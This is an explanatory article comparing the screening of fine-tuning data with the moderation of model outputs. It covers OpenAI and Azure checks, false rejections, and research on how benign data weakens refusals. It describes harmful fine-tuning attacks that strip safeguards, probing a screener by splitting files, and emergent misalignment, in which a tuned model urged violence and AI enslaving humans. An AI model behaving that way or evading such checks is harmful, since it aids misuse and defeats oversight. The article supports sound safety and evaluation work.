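# Screening training data compared with moderating model outputs

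## What do the two checks look at?

A language model is a program that learns to write from a very large number of examples of text. It can write almost anything, including threats or instructions for a crime. A company that trains a model, or runs one for other people, can look for harmful text in two places. Training-data screening searches the examples before the model learns from them. Output moderation checks the model's responses while people are using it, usually together with the prompts that led to them.

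Screening looks at the data used to train a model, which helps cause the responses that moderation looks at. Someone who sees only the data has to guess how training on it will affect those responses.

### From web text to daily use

Suppose a company builds a model and later lets an insurer adapt it to answer letters about claims. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how development teams first collect examples from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful content. This filtering is the first chance to screen the training data. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, comes next. The model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. If the filter missed something, removing it properly means repeating much of this training.

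A pretrained model encodes a great deal of knowledge but has little tendency to refuse anything. The company therefore fine-tunes it, training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. For safety training, that dataset consists largely of demonstrations and human ratings that favour helpful answers and refusals of harmful requests.

The insurer uses a fine-tuning service. It uploads a file of past letters with good replies, and the provider trains a copy of the model on them. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard arrangement, in which the customer decides what goes into the file and the provider controls everything about the training, including whether to filter the file first. Providers do not usually repeat the safety training afterwards, because doing so for every customer would cost too much and might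 undo the customisation. The insurer's letters are therefore the last data the model is trained on, so providers have reason to screen them.

Once training ends, the provider can run the tuned-model test, questioning the new model before letting the insurer use it. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a service that checks the uploaded data and then simulates a conversation with the finished model. Either check can stop the process.

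Once daily use begins, the insurer's staff send prompts, the provider's servers run the model, and a filter reads the prompts and responses. This filtering is output moderation, and it happens outside the model. It can block a response, but it doesn't change the model's parameters (the numbers that training sets), so the same model would write the same response again. It also works only where the provider runs the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on a private machine without a filter, and as Bengio and colleagues point out, a developer cannot recall the parameters after releasing them. Whatever screening kept out of the training data is also absent from the downloaded copy, unless somebody later trains the model on it.

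### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Both checks usually rely on a classifier, a model that assigns text or images to categories such as harmful and harmless. Most classifiers produce a score, and anything that scores above a chosen threshold is flagged. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025), a language model investigates a fine-tuning job and rates its risk from 0 to 10, and a threshold on that scale determines whether the job is classified as malicious or benign. Where to set the threshold depends on how bad it is to miss something harmful compared with flagging something harmless. Google's machine learning lesson *Classification* gives the example of a spam filter whose owner would rather let some spam through than lose a business-critical email.

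Suppose a check has sorted 1,100 cases whose true nature is known, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Harmless | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that the check flags: 60 out of 100, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags: 10 out of 1,000, or 1%. Lowering the threshold usually raises both rates. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor substitute because harmful cases are rare. Google notes that if only one case in a hundred is harmful, a classifier that never flags anything is 99% accurate but useless. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, also depends on how rare harmful cases are. It is 60 out of 70 here, and would be much lower if harmful cases were a smaller share of the total.

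Researchers often use the AUROC to compare two checks without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a check scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. If three harmful cases score 9, 6 and 4, and three harmless ones score 5, 2 and 1, there are nine ways to pair a harmful case with a harmless one. The harmful case scores higher in every pair except 4 and 5, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

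The AUROC can mislead a provider, though, because it covers every threshold, including ones that no business would choose. Egler and colleagues gave their auditor different sets of tools. When it could only read the training data, its AUROC was 0.849. With the full set of tools, which also let it question the model before and after training, its AUROC was slightly worse, at 0.811. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the auditor caught 56.2% of the malicious jobs with the full set and 23.1% when it could only read the data. A company that is willing to turn away at most one honest customer in a hundred should therefore choose the full set.

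Comparing two detection rates requires knowing what each one counts as a case. A pointwise check judges each training example, or each exchange with a model, on its own, while a dataset-level check judges a training dataset as a whole. A 60% detection rate means that a pointwise check catches six in ten bad examples, or that a dataset-level check catches six in ten bad datasets, and neither rate can be converted into the other. A pointwise check that misses 40% of bad examples may still flag nearly every dataset that contains plenty of them. It may also pass every example in a dataset whose effect comes from the examples in combination. The malicious datasets that Egler and colleagues collected were of this kind. Each example looked harmless by itself, and ordinary content filters let them all through.

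### Judging a dataset and judging an exchange

The difference between the checks can be put exactly. Write $D$ for a training dataset, a collection of prompts and responses $(x_i, y_i)$. Write $M$ for the model before fine-tuning and $M_D$ for the same model after training on $D$. The person screening the data wants to know how often $M_D$ will behave in some unwanted way, such as encouraging self-harm. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, define that quantity for a behaviour $B$ as

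$$E_B(M_D) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_B,\; y \sim M_D(x)}\left[J_B(x, y)\right]$$

The trained model $M_D$ writes a response $y$ to each prompt $x$ drawn from a set $P_B$ that is relevant to the behaviour, and a judge scores from 0 to 1 how clearly the response shows the behaviour. $E_B(M_D)$ is the average score over many draws. Since the original model $M$ may already behave this way occasionally, the relevant measure is the increase, $E_B(M_D) - E_B(M)$.

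Anyone who has the trained model $M_D$ can estimate its behaviour by sampling, but the screener does not have $M_D$. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as finding an estimator $\Psi(D, M)$ that predicts behaviour after training from the dataset and the untrained model. It distinguishes this from the pointwise version, $\Psi(x_i, M)$, which estimates how much risk a single example contributes.

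Output moderation is much simpler to define. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) defines a moderation model as a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a harm label for each. That is close to the judgement $J_B(x, y)$ inside the average above. Screening therefore means forecasting the average of a great many moderation verdicts on responses that no model has written yet. This makes it harder than moderation but also more useful when it succeeds, because a correct forecast about $D$ covers every conversation the model will ever have rather than a single pair $(x, y)$.

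The effect of training data also depends on the model being trained, the $M$ in $\Psi(D, M)$. Wang and colleagues trained models on innocuous-looking data built to make them favour New York City. After training, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct named the city as its favourite place more often, but Qwen3-14B's rate of doing so fell from 75.8% to 3.4%. A check that read only the data could not have given the right answer for both models.

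Ye and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to predict a behaviour that each of 64 datasets would induce. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model, given the same datasets, was right 86% of the time. The team had searched for datasets whose effects are hard to foresee, so ordinary customer uploads should be easier to predict. Still, 63% is a poor result for experts, and the model's higher score suggests that the data contain information that human readers miss.

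Moderation is more precise when it includes the model's response. When a model refuses a dangerous request, the exchange is harmless, but nobody can tell that from the request alone. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested classifiers on 6,998 pairs of prompts and responses, of which about 3.6% were harmful. Classifiers trained for the task had a precision of 0.46 to 0.49 when they read only the prompt, so more than half of the exchanges they would have blocked were safe. Precision rose to between 0.58 and 0.64 when they also read the response, though more than a third of the blocks were still mistakes. The comparison is a little unfair to prompt-only moderation, because the classifiers were trained on prompts and responses together.

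The tuned-model test differs from both checks. The tester reads what $M_D$ writes instead of forecasting it from the data, but chooses the prompts instead of taking them from users, and judges the model as a whole. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, for instance, says that the company blocks a tuned model from deployment if too many of its responses fail in any one category of harm. The test estimates $E_B(M_D)$ by sampling, and its weak point is $P_B$, the choice of prompts. Egler and colleagues found tuned models that looked fairly safe on a standard set of harmful questions but behaved very badly on other prompts. Live moderation doesn't require guessing what users will ask, because it checks responses to their actual prompts.

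### Three sources of harm

Some customers want a harmful model. Egler and colleagues assume a customer who tunes a provider's model to get dangerous help from it. Huang and colleagues propose one who wants to get the provider into legal trouble by making its servers give out harmful answers. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that tuning on ten openly harmful examples, at a cost of under 20 cents, was enough to override many of the safeguards in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. A pointwise screener has a fair chance of catching openly harmful examples. But researchers have shown that a determined customer can get past such a screener, so a clean result is weaker evidence of safety when the customer is hostile rather than careless.

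Careless customers are probably the larger group; Huang and colleagues consider accidental harm the more common case. The insurer's archive might contain abusive letters and a few abusive replies that nobody removed before uploading it, and a pointwise screener should find those. Or the archive might contain nothing objectionable and still weaken the model's safeguards. Stanford HAI reports that training on popular, entirely benign datasets had this effect on the models it covers, though less than harmful data did. A search for harmful examples in such an archive would find nothing, and only a forecast about the whole dataset or a look at the finished model's responses could reveal the problem.

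The data that developers gather from the web also contains harmful material. No customer is involved, and usually nobody intends any harm. Bengio and colleagues give the example of virology papers, which may make a model better at helping with dangerous biology. Filtering such material is difficult for reasons that hardly arise with one customer's file. The volume makes careful checking expensive, the text comes in many languages, and whether a passage is harmful often depends on who is reading it and why. Removing too much also makes the model worse at legitimate work.

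After the ten-example training, GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with harmful requests that the examples had never covered, including requests for malware. Stanford HAI concludes that the fine-tuning mostly exposed harmful behaviour the model was already capable of, by removing its safeguards, rather than adding new behaviour. If that is right, the dangerous knowledge in a tuned model's answers may have come from earlier training on web text, and a provider could read the customer's entire file without finding it.

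## How do fine-tuning services check customers' data and the models made from it?

OpenAI checks both the customer's training file and the finished model, and so does Microsoft, which offers fine-tuning of OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud. Both companies document the kinds of harm they look for, but not how much of each they allow.

### A job at OpenAI

Suppose the insurer uploads its file of letters to OpenAI, which first screens the file. When OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023, it said it passed training data through two systems to preserve the original model's safety features. One was its Moderation API, a classifier that developers can also run on their own text, and the other was a moderation system based on GPT-4.

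If the file fails, the job stops and the insurer receives an error message saying that the file either "contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or attempts to create outputs that violate them. Customers have copied this message into several threads on OpenAI's developer forum, including *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*. The first ground is a count of examples judged individually. The second sounds more like a check on what the dataset as a whole would teach the model, but the wording is ambiguous.

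"Too many" implies that OpenAI tolerates some violations. Providers need some tolerance because classifiers make mistakes. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless examples, a clean file of 1,000 examples would produce about ten false flags. If the provider rejected every file with a flag, and the errors were independent, that clean file would get through with probability $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. The tolerance works better as a share of the file than as a fixed number. OpenAI accepts files with as few as ten examples, so a fixed allowance of ten flags would pass a file of that size even if every example were harmful.

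Once the file passes, OpenAI trains the model and tests it for 13 categories of harm. Two cover hate, two sexual content, two self-harm, and two different grades of sensitive data. The other five are threatening harassment, violence, illicit acts, propaganda and advice. Some definitions are clear enough for a customer to apply, such as the one that counts instructions for shoplifting as illicit, but others are circular. The "advice" category, for example, covers advice that violates OpenAI's policies, which doesn't help the insurer work out whether its claims letters are at risk.

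OpenAI's guide doesn't include the pass threshold for each category or the number of test prompts. In it, OpenAI promises customers a list of the failed categories and suggests using it to decide what to fix before training again.

Requiring a model to pass every category makes the test stricter than any single threshold. If a safe model had a 1% chance of wrongly failing each of the 13 categories, and the categories were independent, its chance of failing at least one would be $1 - 0.99^{13}$, or about 12%. The real figure would be somewhat lower because the categories overlap. For example, a model that writes threatening hate will probably fail the general hate category too. Still, a provider that adds categories has to loosen the individual thresholds or accept more wrongful failures.

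The forum thread *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* includes a customer's log of one job. OpenAI's system validated the files in seven seconds, trained the model in about 47 minutes and then began evaluating it against the usage policies. An internal error interrupted one of the evaluations. The system tried it three times and then marked the whole job as failed, although the tuned model already existed. The job therefore fails whether the model fails an evaluation or the evaluation itself breaks. This is cautious, because the alternative is to release a model that hasn't been fully tested, but it means that an honest customer can lose a finished model because of a fault at OpenAI.

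Testing also continues after a model passes. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) describes automated safety tests that run continuously on fine-tuned models, along with monitoring of how customers use them. Repeated testing lets the company apply a better test to a model that passed an older one.

### A job on Azure

Microsoft follows the same order. When it announced its checks for GPT-4 fine-tuning, Microsoft said they were partly meant to prevent deliberate misuse. The data evaluation looks for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm, and grades their severity. The job fails if the file contains harmful content above a set severity level. Grading severity lets a provider treat a rude letter differently from a death threat, which a harmful-or-harmless label can't do. The preview version of Microsoft's documentation doesn't give the level or state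 whether a single example above it is enough to make the job fail.

After training, Azure tests the model in simulated conversations for the same four kinds of harm. Microsoft uses the same approach for its untuned models. If the rate of harmful responses is above an acceptable level, the customer can't deploy the model and receives a message naming the categories. The customer doesn't pay for a job that fails either check. According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, a customer who pauses a job can deploy the partly trained model only after the safety evaluations.

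Azure's four categories (violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm) are broader than most of OpenAI's 13, but none of them clearly covers help with fraud or theft, which falls under OpenAI's illicit category. A model tuned to write convincing scam letters might therefore pass the Azure test, at least as the preview documentation describes it.

Customers cannot adjust the thresholds for either evaluation. Changing the content filter that Azure applies when a model is in use doesn't affect these thresholds, because Microsoft keeps the two sets of settings separate. This separation causes problems for some customers who have good reasons to handle harmful text.

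### Customers who need harmful examples

Suppose a website wants to tune a model to recognise threats in its users' comments. Its training file needs hundreds of real threats, each paired with the response "threat", and a similar number of harmless comments paired with "not a threat". Training on these pairs teaches the model to label threats, not to write them. But a screener that checks each example separately and scores all its text will flag about half the file, far more than any reasonable limit on flagged examples would allow.

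In the earlier dataset notation, the prompt $x_i$ is harmful and the response $y_i$ is not. A screener could avoid most of these mistakes by judging the response in the context of the prompt, as a good output filter does when a model refuses a dangerous request. It can't rely on the customer's stated purpose, since a hostile customer could also claim to be building a classifier. Another option would be to let doubtful files through to the tuned-model test, which is based on what the model writes. The provider would then pay for some training runs that end in a blocked model, and it would depend more on having chosen good test prompts.

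Public complaints show that this problem occurs, though each is one customer's account. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, described a classifier project whose training file failed with a count of 70 for violence. The flagged examples were essential to the classifier, so deleting them would not have helped. Ayala's organisation already had approval to modify the content filters on its deployed models, and asked whether it could change the training checks too. Microsoft had apparently let this customer loosen output moderation but still applied the standard checks to its training data.

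*Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, was started by an academic who wanted to classify political discourse. The academic reported that GPT-4o mini's screening had rejected a file containing crude language and political argument, though the same task had gone through with GPT-3.5. OpenAI's support staff suggested removing the problematic examples, but the researcher needed the full dataset to keep the results comparable. A public benchmark of short political posts from Twitter also failed. Another user wanted to train on moderation examples and found it "effectively impossible". A third had a file of election campaign emails.

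Many of these customers had tried to clean their files first. OpenAI's support staff recommended the Moderation API for this purpose. One customer in the same thread removed the 17 examples out of 900 that the API had flagged, but OpenAI still rejected the rest. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, describes a similar experience on Azure with a dataset that included film and television dialogue. Files could pass the Moderation API and still be rejected because both services also used other filters. OpenAI disclosed in 2023 that the Moderation API was only one of its two screening systems, and Azure's evaluations follow Microsoft's own standards.

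Several customers complained that the error message didn't identify the offending examples. Some split a file into pieces and submitted each one to see which would fail. More detailed feedback would save honest customers a lot of work, but it would also help a hostile customer learn what the screener misses, which is probably the best argument for vague messages. That argument is weaker for customers whose identity and purpose the provider has already verified, and a provider could reasonably give them the line numbers of the offending examples.

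Some of the reports suggest inconsistency. In *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, a customer described running two jobs at the same time on the same data, except that the instructions to the model were labeled "system" in one job and "developer" in the other. One job finished and OpenAI blocked the other, though the label has no obvious bearing on harm. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer's dataset worked for training GPT-3.5 but failed for every GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 model. That could be an error, but a provider might also have good reason to apply stricter rules to a more capable model.

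Customers have also complained about the tuned-model test. In the thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, one customer reported that a model had failed even though the same dataset and settings had previously produced a model that passed. According to a reply in the thread, OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence, so the fault was probably in the test.

Some rejections that appear to be about safety have technical causes. Hassan K (2025) complained that Azure had rejected a dataset of engineering documents and equipment photographs. The error message listed 131 images with CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs), six with faces and one with a person. It also listed 889 files that Azure couldn't recognise as images and 35 that were too large. The job failed because Azure had skipped more than 200 examples. Azure skipped only 138 for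 their content, so the file would have stayed under the limit without the technical problems.

None of this shows how often the checks go wrong. People whose jobs are rejected are much more likely to post about it than people whose jobs succeed, and some of those who complain may have had harmful data. OpenAI reported that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models since the service opened in August 2023. At a false positive rate of 1%, every 100,000 harmless jobs would lead to 1,000 wrongful rejections, so a few dozen angry posts would be compatible with a low error rate, or with a high one if most customers gave up without posting.

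Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft gives a rejection rate, a false positive rate or a detection rate in its descriptions of these checks. A rejection rate would be easy to publish, but it would combine correct and mistaken rejections. Measuring a false positive rate requires reviewing a sample of rejected and accepted files, and measuring a detection rate requires files already known to be harmful. The providers are in the best position to do this work, and without it a customer can't tell whether a strict check catches more harm or just rejects more files.

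### The closure of OpenAI's service

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning, which lets customers upload a file and start a job without a special arrangement. It notified customers on 7 May 2026, and from that day organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job could not start one. On 2 July OpenAI extended this restriction to organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. Active customers will be unable to create new jobs from 6 January 2027.

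Existing tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, which will happen soon for most of them. OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano for removal on 23 October 2026. Tuned versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini are due to shut down on 14 January 2027. A customer who trains one of these on the last possible day will have about a week to use it, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity after that.

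OpenAI explained the closure in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). The company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and formats, that writing a good prompt is now cheaper and faster than fine-tuning, and that fewer uses require a tuned model. One customer on the forum, in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, suspected that the company also wanted to save money. The quoted reasons don't include safety, so the closure is not evidence that OpenAI found its checks inadequate.

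When a customer switches from fine-tuning to prompting, the provider has no training file to screen and no new model to test. An insurer, for example, would put its instructions and a few sample letters into each prompt, and the provider would rely on the original model's safety training and on output moderation. This removes the risk that fine-tuning weakens the safeguards, but the provider also loses the chance to catch a harmful project before the first conversation.

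Other providers still offer fine-tuning, including Google for its Gemini models and Amazon for Anthropic's Claude, according to Sawers. Each provider decides what to check, so OpenAI's 13 categories don't show what others screen for. Azure also still offers fine-tuning, although its OpenAI models are ageing. Microsoft extended training of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for existing customers, but its June 2026 schedule gave 14 October as Microsoft's retirement date for the GPT-4.1 family.

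### Tuning models that customers can download

Customers who still want a tuned model can also fine-tune open-weight models. In May 2026 Azure offered fine-tuning for four of them, including Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, alongside OpenAI's closed models. Microsoft's preview documentation describes its two safety evaluations for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4. They may not work the same way for the open-weight models.

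Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines Lab, lets customers fine-tune open-weight models. As InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* explains, Tinker runs the hardware while customers write their own training programs from basic operations. One operation calculates from training examples how the model should change, and another generates responses from the model. This design is convenient for researchers but makes screening harder. OpenAI's customers hand over a complete file before training starts, whereas a customer who controls the training loop can send examples in batches and choose later ones after seeing how the model responded to earlier ones. To check the dataset as a whole, a service would have to record the batches and judge them together as they accumulate.

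Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) sets contract terms for the models, whether customers use them on Tinker or download them. It prohibits using the models for weapons of mass casualty, malicious code, fraud and the sexual exploitation of children, among other things, and also covers modified versions. Customers are responsible for complying and for the people who use their products. The policy doesn't describe any automatic check on training data or tuned models.

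Automatic checks can stop a harmful project before anyone uses the model, but only if they detect the harm. Contract terms can also prohibit uses that no classifier would detect. The Thinking Machines policy, for example, forbids using a model to decide someone's insurance claim without human involvement. To enforce such a term, the company has to find out about violations, which is hard when the model runs on its own servers and harder when it runs on a customer's machine. The policy gives an email address for reporting incidents.

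Once customers download the tuned parameters, the provider can no longer retest the model, filter its responses or shut it down. A provider that allows downloads therefore has reason to screen data and test models more strictly beforehand than one that keeps the parameters.

But strict checks have a limit here too, because, as Sawers points out, customers can still tune open-source models themselves with inexpensive methods such as LoRA, which trains a small set of additional parameters instead of the whole model. No provider then screens the file or tests the model. The website that wants to detect threats could do this after a wrongful rejection, and so could a customer rejected for good reason.

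## Why can training data with nothing harmful in it make a model unsafe?

A model trained on the insurer's file could help people commit crimes even if every letter in the file passed a check for harmful content. Researchers have found three ways this can happen. Training on ordinary questions and answers can weaken a model's refusals. Training on one narrow kind of bad work, such as insecure code, can change how the model behaves on unrelated subjects. A model can also pick up a trait from another model's writing, even when the writing is unrelated to that trait.

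### Ordinary fine-tuning and refusals

Early evidence came from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They took two models that refused nearly all harmful requests, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat, and trained them on public datasets that developers commonly use to make models more helpful. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with good answers, and LLaVA-Instruct does the same for questions about images. Each model went through the data once. The team gave the models 330 harmful instructions before and after the training, and GPT-4 graded every response from 1 to 5. This is the share of responses that got the worst grade:

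| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Safety consistently weakened more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for the other categories. Both models are now old, so the table is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size today.

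A recipe or a packing list could have this effect because fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters only to make the answers in the file more likely. For an example $z$ with prompt $x$ and answer $y$, training reduces the loss $\ell(z) = -\log p(y \mid x)$, which is small when the model assigns the answer a high probability. The file contains no refusals, so training does not reward the model for continuing to refuse harmful requests. Whether it still refuses them depends on how the parameter updates happen to affect that behavior.

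He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, estimated that push with a standard approximation. The gradient $\nabla \ell(z)$ is the direction in which the loss on $z$ rises fastest, and a training step moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far. Let $z$ be a harmless training example and $z'$ a harmful request paired with a compliant answer. One step of training on $z$ lowers the loss on $z'$ by about

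$$\eta \, \langle \nabla \ell(z), \nabla \ell(z') \rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. In that case, training on the harmless answer also makes the harmful answer more likely, even though the training data doesn't contain it.

The team also tried measuring the similarity of representations, which takes less compute. This method compares the model's internal state at the end of each example, on the assumption that examples with similar representations will change the model in similar ways.

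Researchers removed anything openly harmful from the Alpaca dataset, then scored the remaining examples by two measures, one based on how similar their representations were to those of harmful examples and the other based on gradients. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on different sets of 100 examples. The original model complied with none of 520 harmful instructions. After training on 100 random examples, it complied with 13.0% on average. After training on the 100 examples whose representations were most similar to those of harmful examples, it complied with 71.0%, slightly more than the 65.8% after training on 100 openly harmful examples. It complied with 66.5% after training on the 100 examples that the gradient measure ranked highest, and with 3.8% after training on the 100 ranked lowest.

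Many of the high-ranking examples were lists or arithmetic. To test whether the format mattered, the researchers rewrote the answers to the 100 random examples as lists, and compliance rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. They tentatively suggest that safety training acts mostly on the first few words of a response. A refusal starts with something like "I'm sorry", while a list starts with "1.", so a model that has learned to open with a number has already skipped the point at which it would have refused. If so, the harm comes from the format, and a reader checking the examples for harmful content would find none.

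Similarity is only part of the explanation, though. The gradient ranking worked well only when it also accounted for how far each example was from safe refusals. Without that correction, the Alpaca examples least similar to harmful ones did slightly more damage than the most similar. On a set of maths problems, the representation measure got the order backwards. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) likewise describes the damage as rapid, dependent on the task and poorly predicted by simple similarity.

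Newer models have the same weakness. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 random Alpaca examples. The share of harmful requests that Llama complied with rose from 6.2% to 75.4%, and Qwen's rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. When the team instead trained Llama on the 100 examples whose gradients were least similar to those of harmful data, it still complied with 52.7% of harmful requests, against 76.2% for random examples in the same comparison. Examples whose gradients resemble those of harmful data therefore make the damage worse, but leaving them out doesn't prevent it.

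Guo and colleagues also examined what had changed inside a version of the model with extra safety training. As the tuned model processed a harmful prompt, the internal signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew more. Copying the final layer's state from the untuned model into the tuned one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. Ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful compliance back to 0%. The tuned model had apparently kept the ability to recognise harmful requests but lost the link between recognising and refusing them. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern in three models that take speech as input.

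In these experiments, training lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%, and a customer who noticed that would probably discard the model. But Qwen lost less than five points on the same test, and its refusals collapsed almost as badly as Llama's.

### Why some harmless datasets do no damage

Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) reached a much more reassuring result in *Do as I Do (Safely)*. They used seven datasets whose answers can be marked right or wrong, including true-or-false questions, multiple choice, sentence completion and school maths. They trained Llama-2 7B Chat for one pass on each dataset, in the format an honest customer would normally choose. The tuned models complied with 0% of one set of harmful instructions, as did the original. On a second set of harmful questions, the original complied with 19% and the tuned models with fewer. GPT-3.5,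 trained on one of the datasets, complied with 0.19% of the harmful instructions. They concluded that honest customers with data of this kind are unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident.

One of the seven was GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school maths problems. After He and colleagues trained the same Llama model on 100 random GSM8K problems, it complied with 41.0% of harmful instructions from the same source, which seems to conflict with the result above.

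Eiras and colleagues offer the type of task as an explanation. Alpaca trains a model to do whatever an instruction asks, which conflicts with refusing, while multiple-choice data trains it to pick a letter. This plausibly explains why Alpaca does more damage than a multiple-choice dataset, but it can't explain two different results for GSM8K.

The training settings probably explain more. Eiras and colleagues went through the full dataset once, while He and colleagues went through their 100 problems five times in small batches. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such choices in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*. When they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, adjusting the learning rate, batch size and similar settings reduced harmful compliance from 16.0% to 4.6% with no loss of usefulness. Large updates based on a few examples can move the parameters out of the region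 where the model still refuses. Chance also matters, since the 41.0% is an average over five runs with a standard deviation of 17.5 points.

Kim and colleagues also found an exception to the rule about instruction data. Training on 50,000 examples from ORCA, another general instruction dataset, left harmful compliance at 0.19%, compared with 18.5% for a similar amount of Alpaca. They measured harm crudely, by searching for refusal phrases, but measurement error alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Someone reading the two datasets for harmful content would not have predicted this difference.

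In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B on the questions from Alpaca and Dolly, once with the datasets' own answers and once with answers the model had written itself. The datasets' answers made the model substantially more harmful, and its own answers did far less damage. So fine-tuning alone is not enough to break refusals; the answers have to differ from what the model would have written anyway. The team repeated each run with five random seeds, and in the most extreme case changing only the seed moved the harmfulness score from 0.73 to 0.82.

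Some of the disagreement comes from measurement. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four small models on several tasks. After training on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the models answered everything with a single letter. The automatic judge labelled many of these letters unsafe, even though replying "C" to a request for help with fraud gives no help. As a result, Qwen-3-4B's rate of harmful responses appeared to rise from 27.0% to 48.7%.

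Whether a model looks less safe after training can also depend on the test questions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that training Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, made it look safer than the original on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on GSM8K substantially reduced safety in the same Llama model and in Gemma-2-2B. A provider therefore can't assume a dataset is safe just because it consists of maths problems.

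The insurer's letters are free-form replies to requests, which makes them more like Alpaca than like a multiple-choice test, so the results of Eiras and colleagues offer the insurer little reassurance. Its provider controls the training, so it can reduce the risk without reading the letters. When Guo and colleagues used LoRA instead of retraining the whole model, Llama's harmful compliance was only 2.4% after 100 Alpaca examples, but it rose to 44.8% after 5,000. Gentler training may therefore only delay the problem for a customer with a large file.

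### Emergent misalignment

In the experiments above, the tuned model complies with harmful requests that it used to refuse. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that gives harmful answers to innocent questions.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with working code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, for instance recommending violence or arguing that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The eight questions brought out the effect well, and on a broader set the rate was about 6%. The journal version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026), reports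 rates as high as 50% in some cases.

In one control, training on secure code didn't produce the effect, so code alone wasn't responsible. In another, the team kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The misalignment almost disappeared. The flawed code was the same in both datasets, but in the first the writer was secretly sabotaging a user who trusted them, while in the second the writer was helping a teacher. The model seems to have learned from what the answers implied about whoever wrote them.

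A model can become unsafe without losing its refusals. The insecure-code model still refused most openly harmful requests, so a provider that tested it only with such requests might have approved it.

It is debatable whether this training data contains nothing harmful. A security engineer would object to the code, and an automatic scanner might find many flaws in it. But most content filters look for violence, hate and sexual content, and they would find none here.

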